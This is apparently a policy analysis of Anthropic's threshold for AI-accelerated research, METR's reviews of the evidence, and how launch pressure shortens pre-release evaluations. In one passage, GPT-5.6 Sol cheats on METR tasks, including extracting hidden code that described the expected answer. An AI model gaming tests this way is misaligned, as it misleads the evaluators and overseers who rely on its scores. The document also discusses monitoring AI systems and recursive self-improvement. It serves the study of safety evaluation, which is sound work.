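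Under version 3.4, a company does not meet the threshold if AI only offsets a slowdown in its research. Suppose Fenwick is running out of good ideas, and without AI its progress would fall to half the usual rate. If its AI tools keep progress at the usual rate, they have doubled Fenwick's speed compared with having no AI, but Fenwick has not met the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster pace. If a slowdown elsewhere keeps cancelling out the gains from AI, progress may continue as before.

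That reasoning is sound if the only worry is runaway speed, but it overlooks the risk at a company that depends on AI for half its research, where staff may already struggle to check all the work. The new wording also took effect on July 8, one week before the cut-off date for the models in the August Risk Report. Anthropic admitted in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That is fair, but redefining a threshold when the company's models may be about to cross it is awkward.

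The current wording makes the threshold easier to meet because Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling, which means a forecast is enough. All of Anthropic's November decisions depended on that phrase.

### February to June: below the threshold

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two older levels, the ability to fully automate entry-level research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic had promised to report on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6 as a precaution. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the threshold.

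In its first Risk Report, also from February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any of its weaker models, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not adequately support that argument.

Much of METR's criticism concerned Anthropic's survey of its own staff. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

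The more important criticism was that Anthropic had argued mostly about full automation. AI can make a company's research much faster long before it can replace the researchers, and METR pointed out that this could be dangerous too. By November, the dispute was entirely about acceleration.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. Anthropic had relied on evidence that METR considered inadequate, which does little harm when the model is weak but could lead to a wrong conclusion that nobody would notice when the model is stronger.

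The models were improving quickly. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests before. But it sometimes misread detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. However, the tasks were no longer hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, so METR had to rely partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

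### August: "less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August Risk Report that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", as Zinner recounts. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought its models had since become a key reason the faster pace continued. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it did so with noticeably less conviction than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy.

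The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's own example, that would mean a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold for a full doubling. "Less than a factor of 2" was true, but a reader could easily have pictured 1.3 or 1.5. METR reasonably thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody outside the company could have found this without the private report.

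### METR's November findings

On November 5, METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research and a separate, broader assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

For the broader assessment, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, ending on October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

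The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen before and after October 2025. Its results were close to some earlier estimates in Anthropic's system cards, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, collected. ("RSI" in his title stands for recursive self-improvement.)

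| Estimate | Speed-up | Uncertainty or scope |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, around the end of September | At least 1.5 times | Anthropic's own estimate |
| Claude Haiku system card | About 1.7 times | Anthropic's own estimate |
| METR, Anthropic's index | 1.9 times | 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR, same index with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Range across the alternatives |
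| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 times | Not limited to Anthropic |
| METR, overall judgment | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The index is too imprecise to show whether Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress. The 95% interval extends well below and well above a factor of two, and reasonable changes of method move the estimate by a similar amount. If the index tracked effective compute exactly, the interval would correspond to effective compute growing between 27-fold and about 470-fold in a year.

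METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it was very uncertain. If the 80% figure is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. The RSP's test is only whether it is plausible that automation explains a substantial part of a doubling, and 80% would easily count as substantial.

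The evidence Anthropic redacted includes forecasts of how future models will score, METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, and the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow research down. The bottlenecks matter most for predicting what happens next, because a company short of computing power for experiments could stay at twice the old pace rather than keep accelerating. Full publication might still not have ended the argument. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

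In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Both can be true because the threshold marks the point at which AI research may start to accelerate itself, and a company could reach that point with models still too limited, or too closely watched, to cause a catastrophe. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

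The news coverage left out some of this caution. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's finding was about well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a much lower figure.

### The case for a slower speed-up

Sceptics can argue that Anthropic made one large jump and did not change its general pace. Mowshowitz explains that, if you look only at public models, you can see a sudden step when the Mythos models arrived, with ordinary progress before and after. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, gives a possible reason for the step. Leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic used more computing power than usual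 to train it, later models might return to a slower pace. However, the analysis's rough estimate of the computing power used to train Mythos is about what the industry's longer trend would predict, which weakens this explanation.

METR also had data on internal models, which continue the faster trend beyond the first Mythos models. Adding that data raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz considers this decisive. It is strong evidence against a single jump, but it comes from Anthropic's own index, and the analysis of Mythos Preview raised the possibility that the company tunes its models more closely to its internal benchmarks than to outside ones.

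The figure of 1.4 for all developers is another reason for caution. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the comparison would be weak evidence about Anthropic. The second explanation is compatible with the worry about internal benchmarks, because a company can neglect public tests and still pay close attention to its own.

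The best reason to expect a slower speed-up is that benchmarks mostly measure tasks with answers that a computer or an examiner can check. Research also requires choosing worthwhile questions and recognising misleading results. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but still thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. If judgment improves more slowly than the skills the index measures, Anthropic's overall rate of progress could be well below twice the baseline, even if the 1.9 figure is correct.

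After reading METR's public report, Cotra reached the opposite conclusion, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She had not taken part in her METR colleagues' assessment or seen the redacted evidence. Her reading is reasonable if "about twice as fast" is taken at face value, since the RSP does not specify how certain Anthropic has to be. The public evidence makes a real acceleration very likely, but a best guess of about a twofold speedup, with 1.3-fold still credible, is weak evidence that the pace had definitely doubled.

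### A verdict after 113 days

METR published its review of the July 15 models 113 days after that date. Anthropic took the first 30 days to publish its Risk Report, and METR's review followed 83 days later. At twice the usual pace, 113 days bring as much progress as more than seven months did before.

In the meantime, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and Opus 5.5 around the end of the month. The Haiku model in the table apparently came out after these, since Mowshowitz treats its figure as the last estimate before METR's.

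Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September 1 models rated the risk from automated research as low, partly because Mythos 5.1 was speeding up the company's research "in line with current trends". METR's pre-release findings were consistent with this. METR (2026) tested the model with ten business days of access, the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. But the trend itself was in dispute. If Anthropic was already progressing almost twice as fast as before, a model that kept up with the trend was a reason for concern.

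By the time METR published its verdict, Anthropic also had a newer model almost ready for release. METR had recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 by September 23, and the model came out 47 days later, on November 9. METR's eleven weeks inside the company produced a far better analysis than a quick test could have. But the assessment covered the models in use on July 15, so it had limited value as a check on what Anthropic was doing in November.

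### The prospectus and the November 10 determination

Anthropic announced in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It filed the prospectus on October 26 and amended it twice in the next fifteen days. Companies can be held liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, so they have a reason to be more explicit there than in a blog post.

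The first version warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On November 2 Anthropic added a disclosure to investors that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) mentioned the new safety text alongside the company's quarterly results. Anthropic's admission that it had been late to notice an acceleration deserved more attention than that, because a threshold based on the pace of progress can only work if the company notices when the pace changes.

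The prospectus also shows why Anthropic might have mixed feelings about meeting the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. For investors, faster research is therefore a sign that the plan is working, but it also calls for stronger safeguards under the RSP.

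On November 9, Anthropic announced its new models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company was uncertain but judged in the models' system card that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. It added that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accused the company of gaslighting its readers on this subject.

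The next day, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on anything it had observed in current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The two statements are compatible because the system card covers one model, while acceleration is a property of the whole company's progress, which no single model can show. But people who read only the system card would not have known what Anthropic was about to tell investors. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

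A good argument for relying on expectations is that a trend becomes visible only after several models, and by then the research that produced them is long finished. Anthropic itself wrote that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators". If it had waited for proof that progress had doubled, it would have applied the extra safeguards too late.

The disadvantage is that almost nobody can check the forecast. The filing does not identify the future models or give the amount or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR saw some forecasts but could not publish them. The secrecy is less worrying here because the forecast led Anthropic to a more cautious conclusion than its current models required. Outsiders would have much better reason to object if a company used an unpublished forecast to argue that it was still below a threshold.

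### What the determination set in motion

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop anything. The RSP instead lists work that the company plans to do at this level.

Anthropic will pursue ambitious research into protecting its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers. It had already launched these projects by April 2, so they did not depend on the determination. It also plans to test its own safeguards until its staff are better at finding ways around them than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. And it will systematically examine Claude's behaviour and tendencies, partly by studying the model's internal workings.

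The most relevant of these plans is for an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic records all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the records for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the published principles for Claude. Anthropic told investors that, as Claude does more of the research, the company might "lose visibility" of some processes, to the point where people would struggle to understand and control them. Complete records would help, but if AI systems write most of them and other AI systems search them, people will also need a way to check the systems doing the searching.

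The RSP sets no deadline for any of this. The policy's more demanding standards, such as security against top-tier states and controls that even the chief executive could not bypass, are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own.

Several other rules depend on whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model:

| Rule in the RSP | What it depends on | Position after November 10 |
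|---|---|---|
| Compulsory external review | A heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model | Not triggered until Anthropic concludes that a particular model qualifies |
| Delay while in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | The first part may be met; nothing public suggests that the second is |
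| Delay to match competitors | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Nothing public suggests that this is met |

On a plain reading, the November 10 determination does not make any current model highly capable. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that it concludes "crosses the threshold", and it has not concluded this about any model. It based the determination on future models, and the day before, it had judged that its newest release fell short of the threshold.

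The other reading has some merit. Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that can dramatically accelerate research, and if AI is accelerating research, somebody must be using such systems. If Anthropic later finds that its progress had already doubled in November, the models its researchers were using at the time would seem to qualify, whatever the system card concluded about each of them. The underlying problem is that Anthropic uses the threshold to label individual models, even though a company can meet it through its general rate of progress.

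The rule on delay while in the lead avoids part of this problem. It also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so a forecast could meet that condition before the model exists. But Anthropic has not said whether the models it expects are weeks or years away. Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, which is hard to imagine given OpenAI's announcements about Astra.

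So the determination committed Anthropic to more safety work without clearly activating any of its strictest obligations. The Responsible Scaling Officer will probably have to decide what "highly capable" means here before the next Risk Report. Anthropic could make that decision much easier to check by naming the first model it considers highly capable, or by explaining what a model must do to qualify.

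## How launch schedules shorten and weaken evaluations

METR's November assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. Outside teams that test a single model before its release get much less time, from under a week to four weeks in the cases where the length is public. The company's own testers usually have longer, but they can't do much of their work until the model is nearly finished. By then, managers may already have promised customers a launch date. If training overruns and the date stays the same, the time left for testing shrinks by the length of the overrun.

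### The weeks before a launch

Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable. It therefore held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely, which it had never done for a model before. Internal use began on February 24, 2026. Anthropic published the system card 42 days later, on April 7, and gave the model only to a small number of partners.

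By then the company had tested several snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Experts had questioned the model about biological weapons, biologists with PhDs had taken part in an uplift trial, and outside groups had run their own tests.

Anthropic also discovered some oversights late in the process that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do and overestimating its own ability to monitor the model's written reasoning. With three weeks instead of six, it might have published the system card before finding these oversights.

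Suppose Fenwick also allows six weeks between a finished model and its launch. Training then overruns by three weeks, and the launch date doesn't move. Fenwick might rearrange the work like this:

| Work | Original plan | Plan after the overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Days 1 to 5 | Days 1 to 5 |
| Elicitation | Days 1 to 20 | Days 1 to 7, with the standard tools only |
| Trial with human participants | Days 5 to 30 | A two-day written exercise |
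| Outside testing | Ten business days with the finished model | Ten business days with an early snapshot, before training ends |
| Retest of the final version | Days 30 to 35 | A few spot checks |
| Report and decision | Days 35 to 42 | Decision on day 20, report after the launch |

Elicitation is the easiest work to cut because testers could always try one more prompt or tool, and someone who reads the results can't see what they left out. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 with only simple scaffolds and expected that more effort could produce higher scores.

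Human trials are hard to shorten without changing what they test. The eight-week laboratory study by Hong and colleagues would not have fitted into the six weeks before Mythos Preview's release. A company short of time can run a trial of written planning instead, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

Outside testing can start early if evaluators accept an unfinished model. METR received an earlier snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the release. It also tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2, which let it finish nearly seven weeks before the launch. An early start gives evaluators more time to test and the company time to act on what they find. But further training may make the model more capable, so someone has to repeat the important tests on the final version, near the end of the schedule, when the company has the least time to spare.

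The written report comes last. If an outside evaluator contributes, the company may also need time to check the evaluator's text. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries METR wrote for Anthropic's system cards, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from June 2026.

A shorter schedule also gives staff less time to use the model in their own work, which has become one of Anthropic's main sources of evidence. When Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers, it gave the most weight to its employees' experience with the model before release. It also conceded that its alignment evidence was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less. More computers can't speed up this kind of testing, since some faults appear only after people have relied on a model for weeks.

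Developers can skip some tests without harm. Anthropic did not run its automated AI research tests on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. Running them on another model would have taken time and revealed almost nothing.

### Rushed tests, late tests and late reports

An evaluation can be rushed, finished late or published late, and these problems have different remedies, though critics often call all three rushed testing. A rushed evaluation finishes before the launch but is not thorough enough to support its conclusion. A late evaluation finishes after the launch, or after a deadline in the company's policy. In the third case, the company tests the model properly and on time but publishes the results weeks after people have started using it.

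If Fenwick rushes its water-plant test, its chief executive may launch the model wrongly believing that it is safe. If the test is late, the chief executive at least knows that the result is missing. If only the report is late, Fenwick may have made a sound decision, but the water companies could not question it beforehand.

The best-known late report is the model card, a short form of system card, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google opened the model to the public on March 25, 2025, and published the card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had done safety tests beforehand. That is a reasonable defence of the testing but a poor defence of the delay, because people can still misuse a model that is labelled experimental. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. Such an exemption makes sense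 for a model weaker than those already tested, provided the company publishes enough for others to check the comparison.

Outside evaluators have also published reports after a model's release. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates the group's GPT-4o report to August 7, 2024, 86 days after OpenAI released the model. METR published its Claude 3.7 report 39 days after release, and its reports on GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 on launch day.

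Publishing an evaluation on launch day is better for readers, but the evaluators may not have finished their work. METR's report on OpenAI's o1-preview also came out on release day, in September 2024. METR wrote that it could not confidently set an upper limit on what o1-preview could do, though the model had done no better than the best public model METR had already tested.

### How long the testers have had

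Complaints about short testing periods became public in July 2024, when the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* recounts an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that some testers had less than a week before a major launch. OpenAI denied compromising on safety and said automation had made its testing faster.

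Automation works well for tests that software can mark. With enough computers, a company can run hundreds of hacking attempts in an afternoon. But automation can't make volunteers learn laboratory skills faster, and a specialist still needs days to judge whether a model's research ideas are any good. Many of the automated tests have also become too easy for the best models. The days saved through automation would therefore be most useful for the slow tests, but the *Financial Times* report suggests that OpenAI used at least some of those days to launch sooner.

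Later testing periods were often longer. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. In September 2026, METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, as it had with Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). That is half the 20 business days the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

Other accounts are less precise. METR (2026) describes the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol it received from OpenAI, including the final version and one without safeguards, but doesn't say how long it had them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) mentions that the US government saw the company's plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. The Decoder reports METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview and METR's doubts about the measurement.

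| Model and release | Who tested it | Time before release | What the testers could not do, or did not attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's staff | About a week | Not given | *Washington Post* |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | A week | Test the final version | METR |
| A major OpenAI launch, 2025 | Unnamed testers | Less than a week | Not given | *Financial Times*, retold in *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* |
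| o3, April 2025 | METR | "Relatively short" | Use more than simple scaffolds | TechCrunch |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks | Assess alignment or the risk of misuse | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | Not given | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | METR | Not given | Measure precisely how long a task the model can handle | The Decoder |
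| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | METR | Not given | Set an upper limit on the model's abilities | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not given | Produce a robust estimate of the model's abilities | METR |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | US government | A preview before launch | Not given | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | Ten business days | Run more than a few tests; check the model against Anthropic's threshold | METR |
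| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Ten business days | Assess alignment; check the model against Anthropic's threshold | METR |

These cases show how little outside readers can learn about testing periods, but not that the periods have steadily shrunk. A system card could state in one line how many days each evaluator had, which model version it tested and how many attempts it made. Companies already have this information and could publish it without revealing trade secrets.

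Some of the problems in the table would have remained even with more days. After testing Mythos 5, METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. Tasks hard enough for such a model take a long time to build, so even four weeks may be too short if evaluators start only when the model arrives. METR had already concluded after testing o3 that capability tests before release are not enough alone to manage the risk.

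### How lost time becomes uncertainty

Testers with less time can make fewer attempts, and the number of attempts limits what they can conclude when a model fails. Suppose a model has the same chance, p, of succeeding at each independent attempt. The probability that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability equals 5%, which is about 3/n unless n is small.

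Suppose Fenwick can run 30 attempts a day at breaking into its copied water plants. If every attempt fails on one day, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. If all 300 attempts over ten days fail, that upper bound drops to about 1%. An extortionist who tries ten times to break into a town's water plant has about a 63% chance of getting in at least once at the higher rate, and about a 10% chance at the lower rate.

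Real tests of long attacks often have few attempts. The UK AI Security Institute has a test called The Last Ones, in which a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated computer network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, in at least one of ten attempts, according to *How good is Mythos?*. If it had failed all ten, its true success rate could still have been as high as 26%. (The 3/n rule gives 30%, because it is less accurate for such small numbers.)

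A short evaluation is much better at detecting a dangerous capability than at ruling one out, because a single success proves that the model can do a task, while even ten failures are weak evidence that it cannot. A few days of tests in August were enough to convince OpenAI that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, but they could not have shown that Astra was safe.

The 3/n rule also makes testing look more informative than it usually is, because it assumes that the attempts are independent and that an attacker would use the model as the testers did. If Fenwick's model fails 300 times because its software can't display the plant's control screen, the rule puts an upper bound of 1% on its success rate, but an attacker who fixes the display could succeed far more often.

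Weak elicitation pushes results towards a finding that the model has not crossed the threshold, because good tools can reveal an ability the model has but can't easily create one it lacks. Suppose Fenwick's model would succeed 20% of the time with well-made tools, but only 5% of the time with a rushed team's tools. The chance that this dangerous model fails all 30 attempts, and so gets a perfect safety result, is about 0.1% with the good tools and about 21% with the rushed ones.

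Extra attempts with the same poor tools would not solve this. After 300 more, Fenwick would probably see about 15 successes and become confident that the rate was close to 5%, even though an attacker with better tools could reach 20%. A company with only a few days left will often learn more from improving its tools than from repeating the test.

Some testing problems push the other way. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol used its time-horizon measure, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes half the time. Sol tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

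| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tests |

When METR left out the cheating attempts, the interval ran from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR then had no usable data for several of the longest tasks, which distinguish a strong model from a very strong one. It did not consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol could not fully automate AI research mainly on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

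METR did not blame this on a lack of time, but it noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. An obvious next step would therefore be to rewrite the instructions, close the loopholes and run the long tasks again. That would take an evaluator days or weeks while the company waited.

The same measure was already unreliable for Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that it was the first model with an estimate above 16 hours, where METR considers its results too imprecise for exact comparisons. METR could still have recognised a much stronger model, but it could not have told with confidence whether the next model had improved a little or a lot. A company that promises extra analysis whenever a model is significantly more capable needs to be able to make that distinction.

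### Deadlines in the policy

A fixed deadline for safety tests may protect them from a launch schedule, but it can also rush them. Anthropic's first policy required an evaluation every three months. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late, and that the delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation and led to better tests. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid low-quality, rushed work.

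Anthropic admitted three other shortfalls in the same review. It had replaced the autonomy tests named in its policy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy called for. And some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason through a problem before answering) and best-of-N (having the model answer several times and keeping the best answer).

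Omitting techniques like these can change a result a great deal. A model that answers a question correctly 20% of the time will give at least one correct answer in ten tries about 89% of the time. An attacker who can recognise the correct answer, perhaps by checking whether a program runs, gets most of that benefit. Anthropic judged that all the shortfalls posed minimal risk. This is believable for its 2024 models, which were far weaker than today's, but the company was judging its own conduct.

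The review supports Anthropic's complaint about rigid deadlines. The teams would have learned less if they had stopped on the due date to comply with the policy. Still, doubling the interval was a large response to a three-day delay, and a six-month interval would be far too long at the current pace of releases. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and Fable 5.2 just 69 days later.

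A deadline helps when a company would otherwise put off its tests, but it doesn't ensure that the tests are good, and a company under pressure can meet it by testing less. A minimum testing period would better protect evaluations from a launch schedule. Fenwick could promise not to release a model until its testers have had 20 working days with the final version. If training then overran by three weeks and left only 15 working days before the planned launch, Fenwick would have to delay the launch.

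### Why launch dates are hard to move

A frontier model is most valuable while it is better than its rivals, and that lead doesn't last long. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a new model would lead the market for three months, three more weeks of testing would use up almost a quarter of that time. A rival might also launch first and take the attention and the customers.

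Revenue adds to the pressure, because business customers plan their products around new models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that many of Anthropic's customers rely on predictable releases. The company had encouraged them to expect new models often, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October and the 5.2 models in November.

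Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Trading began on November 19, ten days after the 5.2 models came out, and the offering raised a record $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company has a reason to avoid announcing a delay just before investors price its shares. There is no public evidence that the offering shortened the tests of Mythos 5.2, and METR had finished its part of them weeks earlier.

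In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) warned that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI worse. He wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". In his second essay, he added that the company had often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission.

Governments can also push launch dates back. In June 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and planned to make the models generally available in the following weeks. A staged release gives a company more time to find problems while fewer people are exposed to them. But by then the system card is already out, and the company has little reason to revisit the card's conclusions unless something goes wrong.

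### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had changed its schedule for safety reasons. News reports differed on what it had delayed. Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to a release, but the article describes a delay in training. Johnson reported a six-week delay to the model's release.

The six weeks apply to training. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the relevant passage, in which Amodei writes that Anthropic "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic had planned to start in November and moved the start to January. Amodei also described a separate pause in releases, with no fixed length, and limits on how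 his own staff could use new models:

| What Anthropic delayed or limited | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve alignment and the security of the model's weights |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its classifiers against misuse improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
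| Full internal use of one frontier model | Not given | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring |
| Use of each newly trained frontier model in research on making AI more capable | 14 days | To try out a waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require |

The pretraining delay comes before the model exists, so it gives testers more time only if Anthropic also postpones the launch. Amodei said that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up some, "but far from all", of the lost time. The pause in releases helps more directly, because it lets Anthropic improve its safeguards before the public can use models it has already trained.

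The 14-day rule could also help. Fourteen days include ten business days, as many as METR had with Mythos 5.1. If testers used that time well, they could find a serious problem before the new model started helping to build the next one. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, so Anthropic's own wait is at most about a quarter as long as the one he recommends.

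Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close. He wrote that no incident had caused it and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Those transfers may matter more than the delay, since those staff will still be doing safety work after January.

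The announcement came after weeks of criticism around the share offering. Days before trading began, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke to them. Nolan also reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that some accused it of pushing the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

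Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when it had already raised the money, and the shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45. A sceptic could conclude that the delay was good publicity and cost the company very little. However, rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, so the delay may not explain the rise. If investors do reward caution, that supports Amodei's argument that safety can be a commercial advantage, and other companies would have less excuse for rushing.

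Other critics accept that Anthropic was sincere but think it did far too little. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. But he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that AI can be built safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

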